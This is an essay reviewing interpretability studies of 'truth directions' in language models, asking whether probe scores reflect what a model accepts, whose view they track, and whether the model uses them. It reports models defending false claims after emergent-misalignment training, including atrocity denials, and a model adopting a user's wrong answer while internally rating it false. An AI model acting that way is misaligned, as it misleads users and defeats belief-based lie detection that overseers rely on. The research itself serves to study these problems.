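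### What a premise does to the next sentence

If a truth score reflects acceptance, accepting one claim should affect the scores of other claims that depend on it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and two versions of OLMo 7B, by placing a premise before a hypothesis and recording how the hypothesis's truth score changed.

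One dataset contains school science questions. In one example, the question asks when New York has its shortest days, the premise is 'The statement "December is during the winter for New York" is correct', and the hypothesis gives December or June as the answer. The other dataset contains descriptions of pictures that the model cannot see, such as "Four children are playing in some water" followed by "The children are wet". Schouten and colleagues could deny a premise by changing "correct" to "incorrect", and they read the activation at the full stop after "correct" or "incorrect" in the hypothesis. They fitted some probes to hypotheses alone and others to hypotheses that followed an affirmed premise.

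The table gives average probabilities of truth for Llama 2 7B, from the most accurate difference-of-means probe of each kind. "Correct" and "incorrect" refer to the premise.

| Data and probe | Supported, "correct" | Supported, "incorrect" | No premise | Contradicted, "incorrect" | Contradicted, "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, fitted without premises | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
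| Science, fitted with premises | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Pictures, fitted without premises | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Pictures, fitted with premises | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

An affirmed premise moves the hypothesis's truth score the right way in every row, even when the probes were fitted to hypotheses alone. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe both beat chance and ignored the premise. A truth score therefore doesn't isolate what the model took to be true before it read the text.

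To measure mistakes, they compared each hypothesis with itself. Let p(h) be its probability without a premise, p(h; q⁺) with an affirmed one and p(h; q⁻) with a denied one. The premise effect is

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

and they express every error as a multiple of it. The first two errors are the absolute change that a meaningless or unrelated premise causes, and both should be 0. The third is

E3 = max{(p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, 0}

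which is above 0 when denying a premise moves the hypothesis in the same direction as affirming it. A model that took the text at its word would score 0. The fourth is

E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|

which would be 0 for a model that relied on its own opinion of the premise and ignored whether the text called it correct. If a hypothesis goes from 0.5 to 0.9 after an affirmed premise and to 0.7 after a denied one, PE is 0.4 and both E3 and E4 are 0.5.

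| Data and probe | Meaningless premise | Unrelated premise | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, fitted without premises | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| Science, fitted with premises | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| Pictures, fitted without premises | 0.91 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.54 |
| Pictures, fitted with premises | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

The first two columns count against reading a score as a belief. Random letters that the text calls correct move a hypothesis's score at least 46% as far as a relevant premise does. The larger Llama does no better, and with one of its probes the random letters have about one and a half times the effect of the relevant premise. These errors count movement in either direction, so they show that the score is noisy in context, not that gibberish makes statements look true. Schouten and colleagues conclude that probes of this kind don't justify attributing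 beliefs to a model, since beliefs should be more coherent. They add that the fault could lie with the probes or the models.

On the science questions, E3 is low and E4 is high, so the score depends mostly on whether the text affirms or denies the premise, even though the premises are true and a model very likely encodes the relevant facts about New York's winter. When the text calls such a premise incorrect, the score of the supported answer drops from 0.86 to 0.52, about what it was without any premise. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo was more sensitive in its later layers to whether the text affirmed or denied the premise.

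The results for picture descriptions were different. Denying a description moved the hypothesis in the same direction as affirming it, by 68% of the premise effect even with the better-fitted probe. Gilbert's theory would predict this, with the content of the description staying accepted after the text has rejected it. But a more ordinary explanation is that someone who hears that a detailed description is wrong can reasonably keep believing most of it. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" is incorrect if there are only three children, but those children would still be wet.

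None of this shows whether the model accepts a statement or only classes it as true. When the text says that December is not winter in New York and the score of "December" falls, the model may have accepted a false claim, or it may be working out what would follow if the claim were true, as people do when they reason from a supposition.

### Moving the premise along the direction

In a second experiment, Schouten and colleagues changed the premise's activations in Llama 2 13B without changing the text. They shifted an affirmed premise towards the false end of the direction at layers 8 to 14, over the word "correct" and the full stop after it. They then measured the hypothesis along the same direction. Hypotheses that the premise supports became less probable, and those it contradicts became more probable. Difference of means and a label-free probe that treats a statement and its denial as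 opposites both worked better than logistic regression.

Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing that the direction plays the role of acceptance. Accepting a claim involves drawing conclusions from it, and the premise's position on the direction influenced which conclusions the model drew. It would not have had this effect if the direction only recorded whether the model had classed a statement as true and the model never used that record.

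However, the effect is partial. The largest shift was about 10 percentage points, while changing "correct" to "incorrect" in the text lowered the scores of supported hypotheses by 23 to 28 points with the same kinds of probe. Much of the information about whether the premise is called correct therefore seems to reach the hypothesis by other routes. The experiment also used the direction itself to measure the outcome, so it shows that one truth score affects another but leaves open whether the model's answers change too.

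Drawing conclusions does not require belief either. The driver who only supposes that the bridge is closed also works out a detour, but she drops that conclusion when she stops supposing. An experiment could test for this by ending the supposition partway through the text and checking whether the scores return to their earlier values.

Such an experiment would need contexts that the main studies of truth directions have left out. Every premise in Schouten and colleagues' study is described in the text as either correct or incorrect. Neither they, Marks and Tegmark, nor Bürger and colleagues tested suppositions, antecedents of conditionals or reports of what somebody believes. Questions and quotations have been only partly tested. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* uses the question "Is the following correct?" but leaves the statement itself in declarative form. Schouten and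 colleagues put their premises in quotation marks, but always follow them with a verdict on whether they are correct.

The simplest test would take the passage about Greg, vary only the words before the claim, and measure the activation at the end of the claim. If the score rose for "Greg is a nurse" but not for "Suppose that Greg is a nurse", the direction would depend on more than which content is active. If the score rose equally for both, the direction could not distinguish belief from supposition, and a lie detector based on it would respond to claims the model was only supposing.

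### A sentence about its own score

Jansma's *Truth is not a direction* argues that no probe can match truth on every sentence. The argument adapts the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") by using the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." It needs only a language that can describe the probe.

- If the sentence is true, the probe outputs FALSE for it, so the probe has called a true sentence false.
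- If the sentence is false, the probe outputs TRUE for it, so the probe has called a false sentence true.

The probe is wrong either way. The argument does not depend on how the probe works, so it applies to neural networks as well as single directions. Allowing degrees of truth solves only part of the problem. If scores run from 0 to 1 and negation turns v into 1 − v, then "This sentence is not true" can consistently have the score 1/2, because 1/2 = 1 − 1/2. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score. If its score were below 0.5, it would be completely true and should get 1, and if its score were 0.5 or above, it would be completely false and should get 0.

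Jansma also tried such sentences on a real model, Qwen3.5-4B. A probe fitted to 120 sentences classified 94% of 36 new ones correctly and gave a sensible score to "This sentence is written in English", which refers to itself without creating a paradox. Its scores for the paradoxical sentences followed no clear pattern. Jansma describes this as a toy demonstration, and the argument doesn't depend on it.

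A measure of belief avoids contradiction because a model can believe a falsehood or fail to believe a truth. In a draft letter quoted in van der Schaar's *Frege on Judgement and the Judging Agent* (2018), Frege distinguishes judging, which is an inner mental process, from truth, which does not depend on the person judging. Suppose that a probe reports perfectly what a model believes, and we give the model the sentence "The belief probe reports that the model does not believe this sentence." If the model believes the sentence, the probe reports that belief, so the sentence is false and the model is mistaken. If the model doesn't believe it, the probe reports that, so the sentence is true and the model has failed to believe a truth. The probe is right in both cases, and neither case is contradictory. A contradiction would follow only if the model also believed every truth and no falsehoods.

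## Whose view does the direction report?

If a high truth score indicates acceptance, the acceptance must be someone's. It could belong to the model, the assistant it plays, the people in the text, the user or the general public. We can't tell which from "Paris is in France", because they would all agree with it. We need a statement they disagree about, such as "Light waves travel through the aether", which is false but which Charles Darwin and his contemporaries would probably have believed.

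| Whose view | When the aether claim should score high |
|---|---|
| The model's own, across contexts | Never, if the model has learned that there is no aether |
| The persona's (the character the model is playing) | When the model plays Darwin, but not when it plays its usual assistant |
| A character's in the text | When the text mentions a believer in the aether, whoever the model is playing |
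| The user's | When the user believes in the aether |
| Common opinion | When most people believe in the aether, which today they don't |

The first and last rows predict the same low score here, but they predict different scores for a popular misconception that the model rejects, such as the idea that people use only a tenth of their brains. Few training sets contain such claims, because researchers need settled claims, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) points out that settled claims also tend to be accepted by scientists or believed by most Westerners.

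### Characters in the text

Two early studies, on models that are now several generations old, found that activations hold other people's views alongside the facts.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues examined the label-free method of Burns and colleagues in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). The method looks for a direction that gives the two answers to a question opposite scores. They proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question can meet this requirement, whether it is the right answer or somebody's opinion. Let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that gives the "Yes" version probability h and the "No" version probability 1 − h has a loss of exactly zero, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 1.

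They tested the method on film reviews, asking whether each was positive or negative. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with, and gave her opinion of the review, which was randomly chosen to be positive or negative. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the method of Burns and colleagues and two other label-free methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict whether the review was actually positive.

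Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation. Each prompt ended with a second verdict, "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", so a direction that tracked only whether the two verdicts used the same word would also appear to represent Alice's opinion.

Another of their experiments avoids the repeated word. The model had to choose between two topics for a text. It first saw worked examples in which Alice gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. She had not yet answered for the final text. The probes trained with the method of Burns and colleagues differed only in their random starting values, but almost half of them predicted Alice's expected wrong answer about companies. The two other label-free methods mostly predicted the correct topic.

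Logistic regression with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the information about the right answer was still in the activations. The results are therefore evidence against choosing a direction without labels, but much weaker evidence against truth directions fitted to labelled statements. Farquhar and colleagues also argue more broadly that representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and that a method that searches for consistency cannot distinguish knowledge from any reasonably consistent set of opinions.

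Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, tested whether a language model represents two views of the same events. In one story, the protagonist, a barista called Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a claim about what was in the pitcher and labelled it true or false twice, once from Noor's point of view and once from that of an all-knowing reader. They trained probes on each of Mistral-7B's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Many heads carried the all-knowing reader's view. Probes on most heads did no better than chance on the protagonist's view, but probes on a small group of heads in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy.

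Steering these heads changed the model's answers about what the protagonist believed. Without steering, Mistral answered both versions of a story correctly 31% of the time. Steering along the best direction raised this to 58%, while a random direction gave 32%.

Zhu and colleagues interpret the all-knowing reader's view as the model's own belief. It could equally record what is true in the story, since the model had no belief about Noor's milk before reading the story. Either way, a model can represent a character's view separately from the facts, so a direction fitted to the facts need not match the character's view.

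### Playing a historical figure

A persona is a harder case than Alice or Noor because the model speaks as the persona. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests whether the model's truth score then follows the persona's beliefs. The researchers used 15 personas: ten historical figures, including Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each persona, they generated 240 claims that are false today, 120 that the persona would have believed and 120 on matching topics that the persona would have rejected. If the direction reports the persona's view, scores for the first set should rise relative to the second when the model takes on the role. If it reports what the model has learned about the world, the scores for both sets should stay the same.

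They changed the models in five ways:

- a system prompt describing the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, which never name the character
- persona fine-tuning, on 300 answers written in character
- character training, which teaches the model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's worldview, and then trains it on self-descriptions in character
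- fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which produces emergent misalignment, meaning that narrow training makes a model misaligned on unrelated subjects too

The last method involves no historical figure. To test it, the researchers used other falsehoods, such as denials of well-documented atrocities.

They put the scores on a common scale by comparing them with those of ordinary true and false statements. If those statements have average scores m_T and m_F, a claim with score s gets the calibrated score

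(s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F)

which is 0 for a typical false statement and 1 for a typical true one. The lift is the change in this score. Suppose that false statements average −2 and true ones 2, and that a claim moves from −1 to −0.8. Its calibrated score goes from 0.25 to 0.30, a lift of 0.05.

There were also two behavioural tests. In one, the researchers placed the false claim in the model's own turn, asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." and recorded whether the model defended the claim. In the other, they asked a further question whose answer depends on the claim and recorded whether the model's reasoning was consistent with it. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

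| Training | Lift in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning is the clearest case of a model adopting a role without its truth scores changing to match. The model identified itself as the character in 98.4% of its answers about who it was, but claims that the character believed hardly moved towards the true end of the direction. The model also abandoned most of these claims when challenged. It defended 64.9% of the true claims that the persona would have accepted, so it did not have a general tendency to back down.

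The lifts in the table are not strictly comparable. The figure for character training is the rise in truth scores for claims the persona believed, relative to claims it rejected, at layer 30. At layer 56 the same measure is +0.201. The figure for emergent misalignment, also from layer 56, covers only denials of atrocities and praise for those responsible, but the behavioural rates for that model cover 13 kinds of falsehood, including ordinary factual errors. The misaligned model defended those errors at high rates too, though their truth scores rose by only 0.01. A model can therefore defend a false claim without any matching shift along the direction.

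Fine-tuning can also rotate the truth direction, so the researchers fitted new probes to the fine-tuned models. The choice of probe greatly affects the result for character training. At layer 56, the original probe with its original calibration gives +0.04, a new probe gives +0.201, and the original direction recalibrated on the fine-tuned model's true and false statements gives +0.39. All three are positive, so some real movement is likely, but its size is uncertain. For emergent misalignment, the original probe gives a larger lift than the new one.

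### Truth and endorsement

The researchers also trained a probe to separate the false claims a persona would have believed from those it would have rejected, and it was 95.2% accurate. This endorsement direction is almost at right angles to the truth direction. The cosine between them was −0.003, closer to zero than the magnitude of roughly 0.023 expected for two random directions.

The truth and endorsement directions are perpendicular, so moving a claim along the endorsement direction doesn't change its truth score. The angle is weak evidence on its own that the truth direction doesn't track a persona's beliefs, but the scores support the same conclusion. On average, false claims that a persona would have believed at the time score no higher (−1.10) than false claims it would have rejected (−0.97), while true claims it would have accepted score +0.41.

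This separation helps in interpreting the character-training result. Endorsement cannot account for most of the gap found with the retrained truth probe in Llama, because 61% of the gap remained after the researchers removed the endorsement direction from the activations.

If the direction reflects a persona's view, such as Darwin's, it should also give low scores to truths that the persona would have rejected. Prompting, biographical examples and persona fine-tuning did not lower the scores of these truths significantly more than those of truths the persona would have accepted. Character training did, by 0.146 on the calibrated scale, and the character-trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. However, the drop appears only with the retrained probes, and the researchers matched the topics of the two sets of truths less closely than those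 of the false claims.

They raise two other concerns. A probe fitted to plain true and false statements may measure some other property when applied to plausible-sounding errors. They also fitted the probe to plain text but applied it to statements in a chat format. In that format, the probe still ranked true statements above false ones at layer 56 of Llama, with an AUROC of 0.92, but its performance fell to chance at layers 24 to 30, so the layer 56 readings are more reliable.

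Prompts alone had a small effect on the truth score. At layer 56, for every prompted persona, truth scores fell less for the claims it believed than for the claims it would have rejected. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, where the calibrated figure is available, the difference was only 0.033, about a thirtieth of the distance between false and true. This is far too small to make a persona's false beliefs score as true.

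### Scores that follow a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes in Gemma 3 27B. They used yes-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", placed "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn, and read the activation over that answer. For each question, they subtracted the wrong answer's score along the direction from the right answer's, then added up the differences to get a margin. A negative margin means that the wrong answers scored higher overall.

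The researchers first tested the direction with a short exchange that included an announcement of "opposite day" and two questions with reversed answers. After this exchange, the margin for new factual questions became negative. The direction may have tracked which answer was appropriate, which in ordinary conversations is the true one. To correct for this, the researchers added opposite-day examples, labelled by factual truth, to the training data and fitted a direction that worked in both settings.

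Even this direction changed sign in longer conversations. In one, the assistant talks about its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Margins for general factual questions stayed roughly the same, but margins for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. The answers Gemma gave changed in much the same way:

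| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

For both conversations, the researchers replayed text from other sources as if Gemma had produced it. They got similar results when they held a version of the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself.

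In another test, two copies of Gemma argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin moved back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. This best fits the idea that the direction reports the persona's view. The shifts are hard to explain if it reports the view of any character mentioned, because both opinions were in the text throughout. They are also hard to explain if it reports the model's own view across contexts, since that view should not alternate. The test is also weak evidence that the direction doesn't report the user's view, since the margin followed the side Gemma was playing rather than its opponent's.

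Stories had a much weaker effect than the conversations. When the user asked for a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun and the model's turn contained one, the scores of related questions hardly changed. A story about a language model becoming conscious shifted them somewhat more. A claim's presence in the context is therefore not enough to raise its truth score. It seems to matter whether the assistant presents the claim as its own view or as fiction. This is some of the best available evidence that the direction distinguishes claims the speaker vouches for from claims that are merely present. However, the questions came after the story had ended, when they would naturally be read as being about the real world.

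Lampinen and colleagues argue that because the changes are so easy to reverse, they reflect a role rather than a change in belief. When they added a final exchange in which the model criticised its own statements about chakras, the margin moved much of the way back, though not above zero. But easy reversal only shows that the state is temporary. On the attitude reading, the direction could represent what the current persona accepts, which should change when the persona does.

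The direction may instead still track which answer suits the conversation. After an assistant has praised chakras for several turns, "Yes" fits. Training on opposite day ruled this out for one kind of instruction, but a direction that works in two settings may fail in a third. Lampinen and colleagues concede that reading the activation over an answer already in place gives them no straightforward way to test what the representation causes. They also tested few conversations, and some of the consciousness questions have no uncontroversial right answer. The chakra questions are better evidence because their answers are less controversial.

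In a separate test, they steered activations from before the answer along a direction that normally makes "Yes" more likely. This made "No" more likely after the chakra conversation but still made "Yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation.

### Training models into different worlds

Unlike prompts and conversations, training makes a persistent change to a model's weights, so it can show whether the direction also follows what the model has come to accept across contexts. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of documents about people who use AI assistants. The sets described the same 1,625 situations but gave users different motives. In one set, most users want to help others; in another, to exploit them; in a third, to advance their own legitimate goals; and in the fourth, just to finish the task.

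Before this training, the researchers fitted a general truth direction to sentences about cities and Spanish translations, using the method of Bürger and colleagues, and then kept it fixed. They presented each world's claims as statements with no persona or conversation before them, and scored each statement at its last token. In each trained model, claims from its own world scored higher than claims from the other worlds. This held for nine separate facts about each world, so the result doesn't depend on a single claim.

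If a model represents its own world's claims as true and other worlds' claims as false, adding "not" should lower the scores of the first group relative to the second. This happened in all 12 models, three for each world. A direction that responded only to familiar combinations of words would not have shown this effect. The direction also still separated ordinary true and false statements, with AUROCs between 0.94 and 1.00, so training had not broken the probe.

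The models also acted on the claims. Those trained on the exploitative world attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. One would expect this if the training changed what the models accept and the score reflects that change.

The score may still reflect common opinion. The documents present each motive as an established research finding, so the model could be representing "studies find that most users are exploitative". This is hard to distinguish from accepting that most users are exploitative, because the model's only evidence about its users is what it has read. A clearer test would train a model on documents that report a widespread belief and explain why it is wrong. If the score follows common opinion, that belief should score high.

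### Stable facts and changeable claims

The persona study suggests that a model's truth signal stays stable while the model plays a role, and the conversation study suggests that the signal changes with the context. Their results conflict only on claims that belong to the role, since general facts kept their scores in Gemma too.

Model size does not explain why some models change more than others. Within the Gemma family, the 4-billion-parameter model changed little over a conversation, while the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models changed a lot. But if size were the main factor, the 70-billion-parameter Llama should have changed even more under persona prompts, and it did not.

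The claims in the context may matter more. The Darwin prompt describes a careful Victorian naturalist and lists the subjects he knows but never mentions the aether, whereas the conversation about chakras contains claims about the subject of the test questions. The weak effect of stories suggests that the context must also present the claims as true.

A similar difference could explain some of the training results. Persona fine-tuning used 300 questions on subjects such as the character's identity and memories, while Kumar and colleagues used more than 12,000 documents per world, all describing the motive they later tested. This doesn't explain emergent misalignment, where the training data was medical and unrelated to atrocities, yet false claims about atrocities moved further than the claims of any historical persona. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* suggests that role-play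 selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment changes the model's worldview. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the rotation of the truth direction, since the old and new directions had a cosine of 0.58 after emergent misalignment and about 0.97 after persona fine-tuning.

Where researchers read the score could also matter. The persona study scored statements at their final token in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues scored an answer in the model's turn. The persona researchers got similar results with statements in the model's turn, so the turn alone probably makes little difference. But a statement still differs from a "Yes" or "No" that has to fit the preceding conversation.

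One experiment could separate most of these explanations. A model playing Darwin would argue for the aether over several turns. Researchers would then score the aether claim, another of Darwin's beliefs that had not come up, and some ordinary facts, each as both a bare statement and a yes-no answer.

- If the direction reports the model's own view across contexts, none of the scores should change.
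- If it reports the persona's view, both of Darwin's false beliefs should rise.
- If it follows what the assistant has vouched for in the conversation, only the aether claim should rise.
- If it tracks which answer suits the conversation, the aether claim should rise as a yes-no answer but not as a bare statement.

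## Does the model use the direction when it reasons and answers?

A truth score shows acceptance only if the model relies on it, no matter whose view the score reflects. A driver who accepts that a bridge is closed takes another route, allows more time and warns her passengers. Similarly, if a high truth score means that a model accepts a claim, changing the score should change the model's inferences and choices, even when nobody asks whether the claim is true.

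### Information and use

Chalmers draws on two common tests of what an internal state represents. One is whether the state carries information about something, so that an observer could learn about that thing from the state. The other is whether the system uses the state in a suitable way. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't use them to keep track of it.

A probe tests only whether the model's state contains the information. Researchers fit the probe and read its output without changing how the model works. To test whether the model uses the information, they have to change the state and see what else changes.

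*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* describes criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for whether a model represents a grammatical property: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Use is easy to check in grammar. After "People", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If researchers edit its representation of "People" from plural to singular and "is" becomes more likely than "are", the model was using that representation. Use is harder to check for beliefs, because nobody can predict as precisely what a model should write once it stops believing that a bridge is safe.

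A state can also carry information without any apparent use. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave language models sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that produces symbols while moving between hidden states. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track how probable each hidden state is, and the paper calls these probabilities a belief. A linear probe could recover them from the activations. But in the earliest layers, replacing activations failed to change the predictions accordingly, and in OLMo-2-1B it failed entirely, even when the researchers replaced the whole activation. An accurate probe may therefore be reading a place where changes have no effect. The model could still be using the information, because later layers could recover it from other tokens.

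### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires of a truth direction | A way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It scores truths high and falsehoods low, on claims the model very probably knows | "Paris is in Japan" scores higher than "Paris is in France" |
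| Coherence | Its scores fit together logically and survive rephrasing | "The cup is to the right of the dog" scores high and "The dog is to the left of the cup" scores low |
| Uniformity | One way of reading it works for every subject | The high end means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers |
| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to write | Shifting the score leaves the model's answers as they were |

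Herrmann and Levinstein give two reasons for requiring accuracy, even though people believe many falsehoods. First, if a model has beliefs, the true ones should help explain why it performs so well. Second, an interpreter has to begin by assuming some accuracy. Someone learning an unknown language, for example, assumes that its speakers are right about whether there are chairs in the room, and only later works out where they are mistaken. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but it is hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable for a model trained on much of the internet.

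Uniformity, meaning that the model tracks truth the same way across subjects, mainly helps researchers. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them on a new subject. A lack of uniformity is therefore a good reason not to build a general belief detector on one direction, but a weaker reason to deny that the model accepts any claim as true.

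The general direction t_G does well on accuracy and fairly well on coherence, though it performed poorly on sentences that required counting. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P fails on coherence when a sentence contains "not". The evidence on uniformity is mixed, because probes transfer between many kinds of truth but can give reversed results on unusual kinds of lying.

A direction could meet the first three criteria perfectly without the model accepting anything. The clerk who stamps cards from an answer key is accurate, coherent and uniform, but he can't read the cards and doesn't use the stamps to guide what he does. Stamping "Paris is in France" as true doesn't affect where he would go to see the Eiffel Tower. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses, along with other information, to determine what it writes. On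 their account, the tag could start as a content, as the truth-property reading holds, and count as acceptance because of how the model uses it.

Use is also the hardest criterion to test, because what a model writes depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. Having more true beliefs would help a model whether its goal was to inform people or to deceive them, but what it wrote would differ. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that comprehensive tests for use do not exist yet.

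Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria to linear probes on whole activations and on single attention heads. They report that large models distinguish truths from falsehoods well, and that steering along the probes' directions reliably changes what the models do. Training the probes on varied data gave directions that were consistent across topics, but coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single heads.

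They conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, on which a belief needs to do little more than play roughly the right causal role. This conclusion depends on accepting such an account and on what the steering changed, since a model can change its verdict on a statement without relying on that statement for anything else.

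### Why changing a verdict is weak evidence

In the best-known intervention on a truth direction, Marks and Tegmark steered LLaMA-2 and moved its judgments of translations most of the way from false to true, and from true to false. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as evidence that the model uses the direction. The result does rule out the possibility that the direction is a byproduct with no effect on the model's answers.

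But the prompt in Marks and Tegmark's experiment called for a verdict, which is what the direction holds on the truth-property reading. If someone swaps the stamps on the clerk's cards, he will give different answers about which cards are true but make the same travel plans as before. The experiment's result would follow whether the direction marks what the model accepts or only stores an assessment of the text.

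A direction can shift the model's verdict without having been fitted to truth, since their likelihood direction also moved the verdict on false translations much of the way to "TRUE".

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Kenneth Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested a more natural output, the model's written answers to questions. They fitted probes to individual attention heads, chose the heads that best separated true answers from false ones, and shifted the output of those heads while the model wrote. This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of the first LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions. Stronger shifts made the answers less helpful.

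Here the model wrote answers in its own words, so the shift affected more than a label. But the shift applied to everything the model wrote, so it can't show what happens when a model stops accepting one particular claim. A shift towards cautious or encyclopaedic writing could also improve answers to questions that invite a popular myth. More recently, by contrast, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that steering along a general direction slightly lowered the probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones.

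### A test with a bridge

A better experiment would change the score of one claim and look at a decision that depends on it. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with someone leaving the house in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was using that representation. In their other example, pushing "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity leads the model to recommend a $75 record player as the cheaper option. Both examples are hypothetical, and they didn't run either as an experiment.

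The umbrella example is hard to test in practice because the prompt never states that umbrellas keep people dry, so it has no full stop after such a statement where a researcher could shift the score. The belief is stored in the model's weights, but a truth direction applies to statements the model is processing.

Putting the claim in the text is easier. Suppose the prompt is "The bridge is safe. Driving over it takes 20 minutes, and driving around the lake takes 50. Which way should I go?" The researchers shift the activations over the first sentence towards the false end and leave the other activations unchanged. They also collect the model's advice when the first sentence is missing and when it reads "The bridge is not safe."

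| Advice after the shift | What the direction seems to mark |
|---|---|
| The bridge, although the model now calls the first sentence false | A verdict that doesn't guide the advice |
| The same as when the sentence is missing | Whether to rely on the sentence |
| The lake, as when the text says the bridge is not safe | Whether the model takes the claim to be true or false |

The middle row matters because Ravfogel and colleagues' account predicts something like it. On that account, a low score is the model's signal that the text is unreliable, and a reader who distrusts the text would ignore its claim about safety without concluding that the bridge is dangerous.

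The experiment would need several controls. The shift might only make the model more cautious, so the researchers should also shift "The bridge is closed" towards falsity, which should make the model route drivers over the bridge again. Shifting "The bridge is green" should not change the route. The researchers should also ask for other answers that depend on safety, such as a travel time or the text of a road sign, because acceptance should affect all of them. Even a model that passed these tests might only be supposing that the bridge is unsafe.

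No published experiment described here does all of this, but several do part of it. Schouten and colleagues shifted a single premise along the direction and found that the scores of its consequences moved too, but they didn't measure the model's advice. In their Alchemy experiments, Li, Nye and Andreas changed the information about one beaker in T5's activations, and this changed the instructions T5 then wrote. This is the right kind of behaviour, but they copied over whole activations instead of using a truth direction. Slocum and colleagues got a model to set an oven to the wrong temperature by training it on false documents, which changes far more than one score. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* may come closest in scope, since it combines steering with the other three criteria.

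### Belief signals that disagree

If a model had one state that settled what it accepts, different ways of measuring that state should roughly agree. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, checked this in short conversations. A model answers a trivia question, the user replies, and the model answers again. Tran followed four signals from the first answer to the second:

- the confidence the model states when asked
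- the likelihood of the words in its answer
- the score of a linear probe, fitted to separate right first answers from wrong ones and then left unchanged
- P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being true when it has to choose between "true" and "false"

These are the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions.

| The user's reply | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
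|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

In the last row, accuracy rose from 59% to 84.5% while stated confidence fell. The signals also differed in how well they ranked answers, which wouldn't happen if a signal had only dropped by the same amount after every message. After the user pushed a wrong answer, P(True) still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.86, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65. Tran argues that signals can't all estimate a single underlying confidence if they respond to different messages and give conflicting readings of the same conversation.

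When the user talked the model out of a right answer, P(True) for the answer it now gave fell by 0.845 on average. The model adopted the user's answer but, when asked for a verdict, rated it as very probably false. A verdict can therefore differ from what guides the model's answer, and an experiment that measures only "TRUE" and "FALSE" would not detect the difference.

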